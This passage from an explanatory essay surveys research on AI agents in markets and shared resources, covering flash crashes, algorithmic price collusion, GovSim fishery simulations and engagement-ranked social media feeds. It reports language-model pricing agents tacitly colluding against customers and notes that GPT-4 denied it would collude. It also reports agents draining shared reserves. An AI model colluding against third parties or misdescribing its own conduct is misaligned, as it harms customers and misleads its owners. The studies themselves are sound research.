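The total becomes very sensitive to *k* as *k* approaches 1. Raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total, even if no single investor's behaviour changes much. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until something else stops them, such as new buyers or a trading halt.

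The value of *k* depends partly on how alike investors are. Suppose it is 0.9 when all funds follow the same selling rule. If a third of them hold their shares instead, *k* drops to 0.6 and the total fall is 5 per cent rather than 20. If that third bought shares when they became cheap, the fall would be smaller still. This is why economists worry about correlated behaviour. If many AI systems share a model, data or training, they may all sell at the same moment.

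A trading halt interrupts the sequence. With *k* at 0.9, stopping after the first five falls would limit the loss to about 8 per cent. But the selling would resume afterwards unless buyers arrived or sellers found money elsewhere during the halt. The five-second halt in 2010 probably worked so well because no news about American companies justified the last few minutes of the fall.

AI could make traders more alike or more varied, and variety helped in the crash of 6 May 2010. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more E-mini futures contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders with different strategies bought most of the excess, probably because they could buy the E-mini and sell the matching shares. This kept buyers in the futures market but carried the fall into the share market. AI systems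 that looked for such opportunities could provide more buyers in a crisis but also spread it faster. The programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, so the crash is poor evidence of how alike AI traders would be.

### How programs learn not to undercut each other

In an ordinary cartel, sellers secretly agree to keep prices high. Tacit collusion has the same effect without any agreement or communication. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to cut theirs if it does. Competition law generally prohibits the agreement, so collusion without one is much harder to prosecute.

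Economists long thought of this as something people did. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could do it too. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for every price it might charge in every situation it might face. At first it picks prices at random. After each round, it updates the score of the price it chose:

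new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Over time, the program experiments less and picks the price with the highest score more often.

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 scores to learn. The programs knew nothing about demand and couldn't communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings and measured the result as

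Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 when the sellers compete fully and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. Across the settings tested, it averaged between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might just have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. But these programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give little weight to future profits, by lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish price cuts, also made only modest extra profits.

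The main weakness of this result is that the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half, although prices began to rise much earlier. Other economists have argued that some apparent collusion occurs because programs stop experimenting too soon, or that it depends on details of how the programs learn.

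In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. One method, called UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. The results show that learning by trial and error doesn't generally lead to high prices. They don't refute Calvano and colleagues, who used a different method and a market in which undercutting wins only some of the customers.

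### Language models that set prices

Large language models avoid the problem of slow learning because their developers have already trained them on vast amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in much the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation.

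The agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, but how high depended on seemingly harmless wording in their instructions. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Agents given either set kept prices above the competitive level, but those given the first earned profits close to those of a monopoly. In a later test, telling the agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference.

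To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it otherwise would have, so avoiding a price war was at least part of the reason for its prices, and not just something it wrote to explain a choice it would have made anyway. A seller might not discover this by asking the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

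Newer models can behave the same way. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that emphasised profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under full competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. Profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Other researchers have tried to break the pattern. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. They varied how far ahead the agents looked, what they could see and how many of them competed:

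| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less information about past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

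Collusion requires each seller to detect price cuts and to take into account the punishment that follows. The first condition failed when agents lacked their rivals' price history, and the second failed when they considered only the next round. A difference in size between the two models had almost no effect, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing companies' models would restore competition in a market with four sellers, which ought to make collusion difficult. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20 a round. A seller that cut its price alone to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08 each, about what they would earn under full competition. Lee ran every even combination of cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek 20 times, with 200 rounds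 per run.

The results depended heavily on the model. Four copies of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four copies of Gemini 72 per cent, and four copies of DeepSeek's model 24 per cent. Four copies of GPT captured none. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so they lost business, and the customers who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged.

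Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Markets that included Gemini tended to have higher prices than the single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them. Prices tended to be lower than suggested in markets that included Claude, because Claude cut its prices when its rivals did. Only a market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

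Keppo and colleagues and Lee both found that using different models isn't enough to stop collusion. Both also found only weak collusion among four DeepSeek agents, but Lee's Claude and Gemini agents colluded strongly in a market of four, so having more sellers protects less against collusion than the DeepSeek results suggest. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the results are little evidence of how the strongest models would set prices.

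The way a firm uses a model also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high, even for identical products, if they set a new price every round after reading the full history of their rivals' prices. When two agents instead read a summary of their own results and updated a range of prices every 25 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

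### Traders who hold back

Collusion could also affect share prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two speculators know an asset's true value and other investors don't. A speculator who buys a lot of an underpriced asset pushes its price up, which reveals to other investors that it is worth more. The two speculators earn most if both limit their trading, but each is tempted to trade more than the other.

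Dou and colleagues let Q-learning programs trade in 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. The market became less liquid, meaning it was harder for others to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately. Some sessions took 20 million rounds to settle and others about 50 billion. At a thousand trades a second, that is between six hours and eight years of trading.

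The programs reached this result in two ways, which Dou and colleagues called "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, there was little random trading, so an unexpected price movement showed that somebody had traded too aggressively. The programs then all traded aggressively for a time, which punished everyone. In the second, there was too much random trading for price movements to reveal who had traded aggressively, but profits still stayed high. An aggressive strategy sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck, and after such a loss a program tended to abandon the strategy and never learn that it was usually profitable. The programs therefore traded cautiously and made more money.

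In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for similar reasons. Calvano and colleagues take a useful middle position and call high profits collusive only when the threat of punishment sustains them. By that standard, only the first kind of behaviour is collusion, and the second is a mistake that happens to be profitable.

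The distinction affects the remedy, because better learning methods should correct a mistake. Dou and colleagues doubt that traders would adopt them. If one speculator used a better program, the others would have to follow, and competition would wipe out most of their profits. But the first to upgrade would still gain for a while, so the speculators face a social dilemma and may upgrade anyway.

### What has happened so far and what officials fear

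The strongest evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted it, but not where only one had, as one would expect if the programs were reacting to each other. Another study found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues also cite research showing that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, since a program can raise margins just by learning what customers will pay.

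Firms have started to use generative AI for the same purpose. Delta Air Lines, for example, said it would use generative AI to set some domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues note that this use is too recent to have produced much public data. So the evidence that language models collude comes from simulations, most of them with a handful of sellers, a fixed product and no new competitors. Real sellers face more complications, but they may also have more ways to coordinate. When Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let models message one another in a simulated business, the models used the messages to collude.

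Officials have made stronger claims than this evidence supports. A senior official at the US Justice Department warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. The simulation by Dou and colleagues shows how such cooperation could arise, but it can't establish that this has happened in real markets.

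Prosecutors may not need to settle this before they act. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, another Justice Department official, told competition lawyers that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He argued that a company which doesn't understand its own pricing technology can't claim to take competition law seriously. The department has also sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, over information shared between competitors. The finding that agents with unequal data collude less gives some support to targeting information sharing.

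Telling the agents not to collude is a less certain remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected how GPT-5-mini set prices. But in another 2026 experiment, in which two language models decided how much to produce, a written prohibition didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Enforcers would also have to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it, so a fine for leading prices upwards would have missed the agents that gained most.

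Crashes are easier for institutions to deal with than collusion. The flash crash was obvious and hurt many of the firms involved, so the exchange and the traders both wanted it to stop. The E-mini market already had a safeguard, and regulators published an explanation within five months and introduced trading pauses for individual shares. Overcharging is harder to see because nobody knows what the competitive price would have been and the sellers do not want to find out.

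The pricing experiments also bear on whether aligned AI systems could help rivals cooperate. Several of the agents escaped a social dilemma by giving up the quick gain from undercutting, and they ended up better off than if they had competed. Optimists hope AI advisers could help firms or countries in a dangerous race do the same. But the cooperation in the experiments came at the expense of customers, who had no agent in the market. It also happened without any loss of control, since any seller could have switched its agent off. Making the agents more honest with their owners wouldn't necessarily help, because a seller who learned that prices were well above the competitive level would have little reason to lower them.

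## Overuse of shared natural resources

Pricing agents that hold back from competing profit at their customers' expense, whereas restraint in a fishery would help everyone. Even so, fishers often catch too much. Economists call fisheries, forests and aquifers common-pool resources, because many people can draw on them and it is hard to keep anyone out. Several research teams have tested whether AI agents deplete a shared resource when each follows its instructions.

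### A lake shared by five agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, a simulation for language models called GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to that limit.

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the lake is full again. Over a year the agents catch 600 tons, or 120 each. If each takes 12 tons, the lake is empty in the third month:

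| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons of fish, but only 40 are left. *Kant-Q* (2026) explains that GovSim then hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a random agent that still wants more. This brings the total catch to 160 tons, an average of 32 per agent.

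This differs from the two-firm example, where removing the checks was the better choice whatever the other firm did. If four agents take 10 tons each a month and the fifth takes 12, the lake lasts until the fifth month, and the agent that takes more ends up with about 56 tons instead of 120. Taking more makes sense only if the agent cares little about later months or expects the others to empty the lake anyway. If the other four take 12 tons each, the lake is empty in the third month whether the fifth takes 12 or 10, so one agent's restraint can't save it.

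### What language models did

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. Most models used up the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o, the best of them, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs.

Many of these models didn't understand the problem. When Piatti and colleagues asked them separately how much to take, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. The resource lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the limit above which everyone's catches would shrink the stock. They meant the sentence to prompt the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the result of the arithmetic, so it is unclear which helped.

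Later methods have done much better on the same lake. *Kant-Q* describes a form of Q-learning in which the agents settled on 10 tons each and kept the lake full. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language models first work out whether their roles overlap and whether they share a resource. In its example, all five agents took 10 tons in the first month, though nobody had proposed that figure. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, at least on a lake with such simple rules.

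### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. The researchers asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for users who put either the group or themselves first. Each model then turned its strategies into code, so the researchers could run large groups cheaply. In the resource game, every player takes either a modest share or twice as much in each of 20 rounds. Players can't communicate, and they see only how many others took the modest share.

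When every strategy put the group first, Claude's and GPT's strategies did well in groups of all sizes. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 their results were only halfway between the worst and best possible.

In a further simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four were 91 per cent of the way from the worst result to the best. Groups of 64 were only 15 per cent of the way there, and most users had switched to selfish instructions.

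Group size matters partly because a larger group spreads the damage. A player who doubles its take in a group of four removes an extra eighth of the stock and will notice the loss, but in a group of 64 it removes only an extra 128th. Large groups also almost always include selfish players. If half of all players are selfish, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of having none. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion, so there are no thriving cooperative groups for other players to copy.

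This simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues treat it as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. The fault also lies mainly in what the users asked for, since a selfish user's agent did what it was asked to do. Willis and colleagues also mention a small real case in which AI companies' programs, competing to collect training data, sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

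### A shared battery that agents could have saved

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) examines scarcity instead of group size. In its experiment, four copies of a model managed electricity for four users who had a surplus by day and ran short at night. Each agent could store its surplus, give some to a shared reserve, switch off part of its demand or draw on the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own user supplied throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but didn't ask it to protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

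Together the four users needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve each round. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied this maximum rate. When the reserve could regain up to 13.75 kWh a round, none of the three models tested (from OpenAI, Google and xAI) depleted it. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, it ran out within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The agents kept their users well supplied early on but then had to buy electricity from the grid, almost all of it in the second half of the run.

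The agents could have avoided draining the reserve. The gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh is less than half a kWh per user, out of a nightly demand of 10. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a plan that would have preserved the reserve if all four agents had followed it. They also calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 per cent.

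The agents acted as if they were impatient, although their instructions covered the whole run, and they let down their own users as well as one another. So selfishness doesn't explain the result, and the experiment is weaker evidence that loyal and competent agents would ruin a shared resource. Gemini came much closer to preserving the reserve when it reasoned for longer, which gives some support to people who expect better AI to solve the problem, but longer reasoning didn't help the GPT or Grok agents.

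### Communication, penalties and rules

Neither of these experiments let the agents bargain or punish anyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise her findings as showing that people can avoid depletion by monitoring use, penalising those who take too much (mildly at first) and making rules at several levels. An anonymous group that can't talk has none of these protections. Based on Ostrom's work, we would expect people to do badly under those conditions too, so the agents' failures don't show that they are worse than people at sharing.

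GovSim gives some direct evidence that communication reduces overuse. When Piatti and colleagues stopped their four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 per cent. Communication didn't always protect the group from a newcomer told to pursue only its own profit. With such a newcomer present, GPT-4o's agents lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, though in some runs they persuaded the newcomer to take less.

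Unequal power is harder to overcome. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people. Four AI agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, up to $120. With equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The temptation to take money was weak, however, because agents also earned a share of whatever they left. Taking $3 earned an agent 1 point but reduced its earnings from its share of the pool by 0.75 of a point.

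Borah then let one agent, the "king", act last and take as much as it liked. GPT-5's groups had survived every run when all agents were equal, but none lasted the full 12 rounds with a king. Only GPT-4o's groups lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a king, because its kings took little until the final round. Real fisheries and oil fields often have a dominant user, so success in groups of equals may not carry over to them.

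In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested in September whether agents could write rules for themselves. Five agents sharing GovSim's simulated lake proposed laws as short computer programs, tried them out in a copy of the simulation and voted on them. The software enforced every law that passed. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to survive, so the group needed 35 tons.

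On a healthy lake that could supply 50 tons a month, the lake lasted and nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5 per cent without it. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank and it could supply only 28 tons a month, the share was 2.5 per cent with self-government and zero without it.

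Twenty-eight tons is exactly enough for four agents, so the group could have survived by expelling one early enough. The agents often proposed expulsion laws but nearly always voted them down. To find out why, Rehm had agents vote on versions of one such law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be expelled, but 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Giving the group a stock of 100 tons to share out raised the survival rate on the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent, usually without any expulsions.

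These results give limited support to the hope that aligned systems could design cooperation for the people they serve. The agents easily thought of rules but struggled to agree on who should bear the loss, which is also where Krueger expects bargaining between rivals to fail. They also had an advantage over real rivals because the software enforced whatever they agreed.

### AI in oil fields and mines

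In real extraction, AI mostly helps people find and produce a resource, while companies and governments still decide how much to take. The oil and gas industry has used advanced computing for longer than most, and its companies ran 24 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2024, according to RiEnergia. EY's *Applying AI in oil and gas* reports that more than 92 per cent of oil and gas companies in a survey were investing in AI or planned to within two years. AGBI's *Oil and gas companies place trust in AI* (2024) reports that Abu Dhabi's state oil company awarded a $920 million contract for what it calls an AI-driven system to monitor and control more than 2,000 wells by 2027.

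It is less clear how much extra oil this has produced. The head of Kuwait's state oil company told S&P Global that AI analysis had helped place three offshore wells and led to "major discoveries". He expected the first well alone to open up reserves equal to three years of the country's production. But he was describing his own company's success, and nobody knows what it would have found without AI. The AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, reported good results at another producer but cautioned that the industry hadn't used today's AI long enough to know what results are typical.

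Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025) draws on a report from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie to describe how AI could make another trillion barrels available. It adds that analysts thought both the optimism and the outrage about this prospect might be overstated. A Wood Mackenzie executive said the world already had enough oil to meet any likely demand for decades. If so, finding more matters mainly when it is cheaper than existing supplies.

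An earlier estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reported by UGcenter, was more modest: digital technology in general could cut production costs by 10 to 20 per cent and increase recoverable oil and gas by about 5 per cent. The IEA expects similar uses in mining, where it thinks AI could help companies find more minerals, cut costs and reduce environmental damage, according to Renewable Watch's *Energy and AI* (2025). These are estimates of what the technology could do, not measurements from working mines.

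### When efficiency increases consumption

Reducing waste with AI may not protect natural resources, as many people hope it will, because greater efficiency can increase total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this problem in 1865, when he was worried that Britain would run out of coal. More efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people found new uses for it. British coal production didn't peak until 1913, according to *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Fix, 2024).

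Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Its size depends on price elasticity, which measures how much use changes when the price changes. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in price increases use by about 1.5 per cent.

Suppose trucks become twice as efficient, and fuel is the only cost of moving goods. Each delivery then costs half as much. If the elasticity is 1.5, the number of deliveries rises to 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times what it was. Each one needs half the fuel, so total fuel use rises to 1.4 times the old level. With other elasticities the result is different:

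| Price elasticity | Deliveries | Fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

Greater efficiency reduces total fuel use if the price elasticity of demand for deliveries is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. In reality, fuel is only part of the cost of a delivery, so doubling efficiency would cut the price by less than half and the rebound would be smaller. These elasticities are illustrative, and the true figure varies by product.

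AI that makes oil cheaper to extract differs from AI that makes trucks more efficient, because it doesn't reduce the fuel needed for each delivery. If the price of oil fell by 10 per cent and the elasticity of demand was 0.5, people would use about 5 per cent more oil, with no fuel savings to offset the increase.

### An economy built to extract

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about global risks, said in July 2024 on the podcast The Great Simplification that he thinks AI will do far more to increase resource extraction than to reduce it. He considers the electricity, water and metals that AI itself needs the smallest part of the harm, although they get the most attention. AI also helps oil and mining companies find deposits and work them more cheaply, so places that weren't worth mining become profitable, and "areas that were ecosystems now become mines". He also argues that AI makes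 the whole economy grow, and that even a software company's profits end up paying for buildings, travel and goods.

His argument rests on externalities. Companies don't pay for most of the damage they do to nature, and one that paid voluntarily would lose business to competitors that didn't. Companies build AI to serve this market, so he expects AI to speed up whatever the market already rewards. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. It is a structural harm by the one-agent test, because if one company chose not to drill a well, another probably would.

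The host, Nate Hagens, supported this by pointing out that the world had become 36 per cent more energy efficient since 1990 while its energy use had risen by 63 per cent. Those figures don't show that efficiency caused the increase. Together, they mean that people were getting about 2.2 times as much out of energy as before (1.63 × 1.36). Population and incomes also grew, and without the efficiency gains the same growth would have needed still more energy. Schmachtenberger said he wasn't an expert on the detailed figures. His claim that 92 per cent of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies probably comes from EY, whose figure included companies that were only planning to invest.

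AI can also reduce damage. Schmachtenberger accepts that sensors and AI can find leaks in oil and gas pipelines, and RiEnergia lists reducing methane emissions among the industry's current uses of AI. The Kuwaiti oil company says AI has helped it burn off less waste gas as well as find more oil. Adoption may also be slower than Schmachtenberger fears, which would delay both the benefits and the harm. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA found the energy industry's use of AI slow and fragmented, held back by poor data and a lack of skills.

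Whether AI protects a resource or depletes it may depend mostly on whether anyone limits the total take. If a fishing fleet had a fixed quota, AI that located fish more accurately would let it catch that quota with less fuel. Without a quota, the same AI could help the fleet deplete the fish stock sooner. Schmachtenberger worries that AI that analyzes daily satellite images will make mass surveillance possible, but a fisheries inspector could use the same images to look for boats in closed waters.

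Schmachtenberger wants limits of this kind for energy, such as a law requiring a megawatt of fossil fuel capacity to be closed for every new megawatt of renewable power. He doubts that a law alone would be enough, because companies that lost money because of it would hire more lobbyists and try to reverse it.

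## Social media feeds and the competition for attention

Attention is limited too, and publishers, politicians and advertisers compete for it on social media. The companies that run these sites use AI to decide whose posts people see. Feeds are a good test of whether AI that pursues an ordinary business goal can harm the public, because nobody at Facebook or Twitter set out to make people angrier at one another.

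### How ranking works

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which means anything a user does in response to a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The process usually runs roughly like this:

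1. The platform gathers posts that the user might see.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in each way.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by the number of points it gives that response, and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.
5. The user's actual responses become training data for later predictions.

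Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a long comment on it. For a post attacking a political party, the chances are 5 and 4 per cent. If a like is worth 1 point and a long comment, furious or kind, is worth 30, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the attack scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25. The attack therefore appears above the photo in the feed, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

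Publishers can see which of their posts spread, so they write more posts like those. Users tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. Over time, how a feed ranks posts can change what people write and whom they follow.

### Facebook's change in 2018

The probabilities in that example are invented, but the points are the ones Facebook adopted in 2018. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the change for the Wall Street Journal from internal documents. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He said research had found this better for them than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

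The company also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new measure, called "meaningful social interactions", gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other.

The change worked commercially. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

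But Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the company's most divisive posts were spreading best. One, about things white people say, drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care did poorly, and his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but ended up using what worked.

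The parties were in a social dilemma. A party that stayed polite would lose its audience to nastier ones, but if they all turned nasty, none would gain an advantage. By the one-agent test, this is a structural harm, since one party's restraint would have changed little. Facebook, however, could change the ranking for everyone at once.

Facebook's data scientists suggested ways to do so. In spring 2020 the company reduced the boost it gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but wouldn't launch it if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The harm was an unintended side effect, but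 people at the company knew about it for at least two years.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some of them had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation and that a Facebook team worked to limit this. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the change did no harm.

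The documents are imperfect evidence, however. BuzzFeed lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had a reason to blame the algorithm. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties believed hostility would get them seen, but not of how much angrier the public became.

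### What the experiments measured

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the most recent political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people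 said they wanted to read.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by what each user said they wanted. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. Loyal AI might therefore not solve the problem, because a feed that served each user faithfully might still leave the public divided.

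Other experiments found almost no effect on attitudes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics during the 2020 American election. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and measured their feelings about political opponents up to three months later. Milli and colleagues report that these feelings did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the usual ranking. A companion study found that reshares, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for spreading anger, had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

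In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly changed how much hostile content people saw. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, it moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

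People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could be close to zero or as high as 4 degrees. The survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure how long the effect lasted.

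These findings are compatible. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about their general attitudes weeks or months later. A chronological feed also changes many things at once and can still contain plenty of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 90% of the posts they targeted, so they had a better chance of finding an effect.

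None of the three experiments could measure the effect that BuzzFeed and the Polish party described. Suppose ranking has led publishers to make every post 20 points more hostile on some scale, and showing users the most hostile of those posts adds another 2. An experiment that switches a few thousand users to a chronological feed would detect the 2 points but miss the 20, because both groups still read posts from the same publishers. Small results from such experiments therefore suggest that the selection of posts does limited harm to individual users, but they don't show how much ranking has changed politics as a whole.

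Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect on how often people visited X or reshared or liked posts. If that holds, a platform could show people less hostility without losing much business, and the trade-off may be smaller than Zuckerberg feared. However, resharing fell from 0.74 to 0.46 per cent of posts when people saw less hostility. The experiment was too small to tell whether that drop was due to chance, but a company would care about a loss of that size.

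### Division without a ranking algorithm

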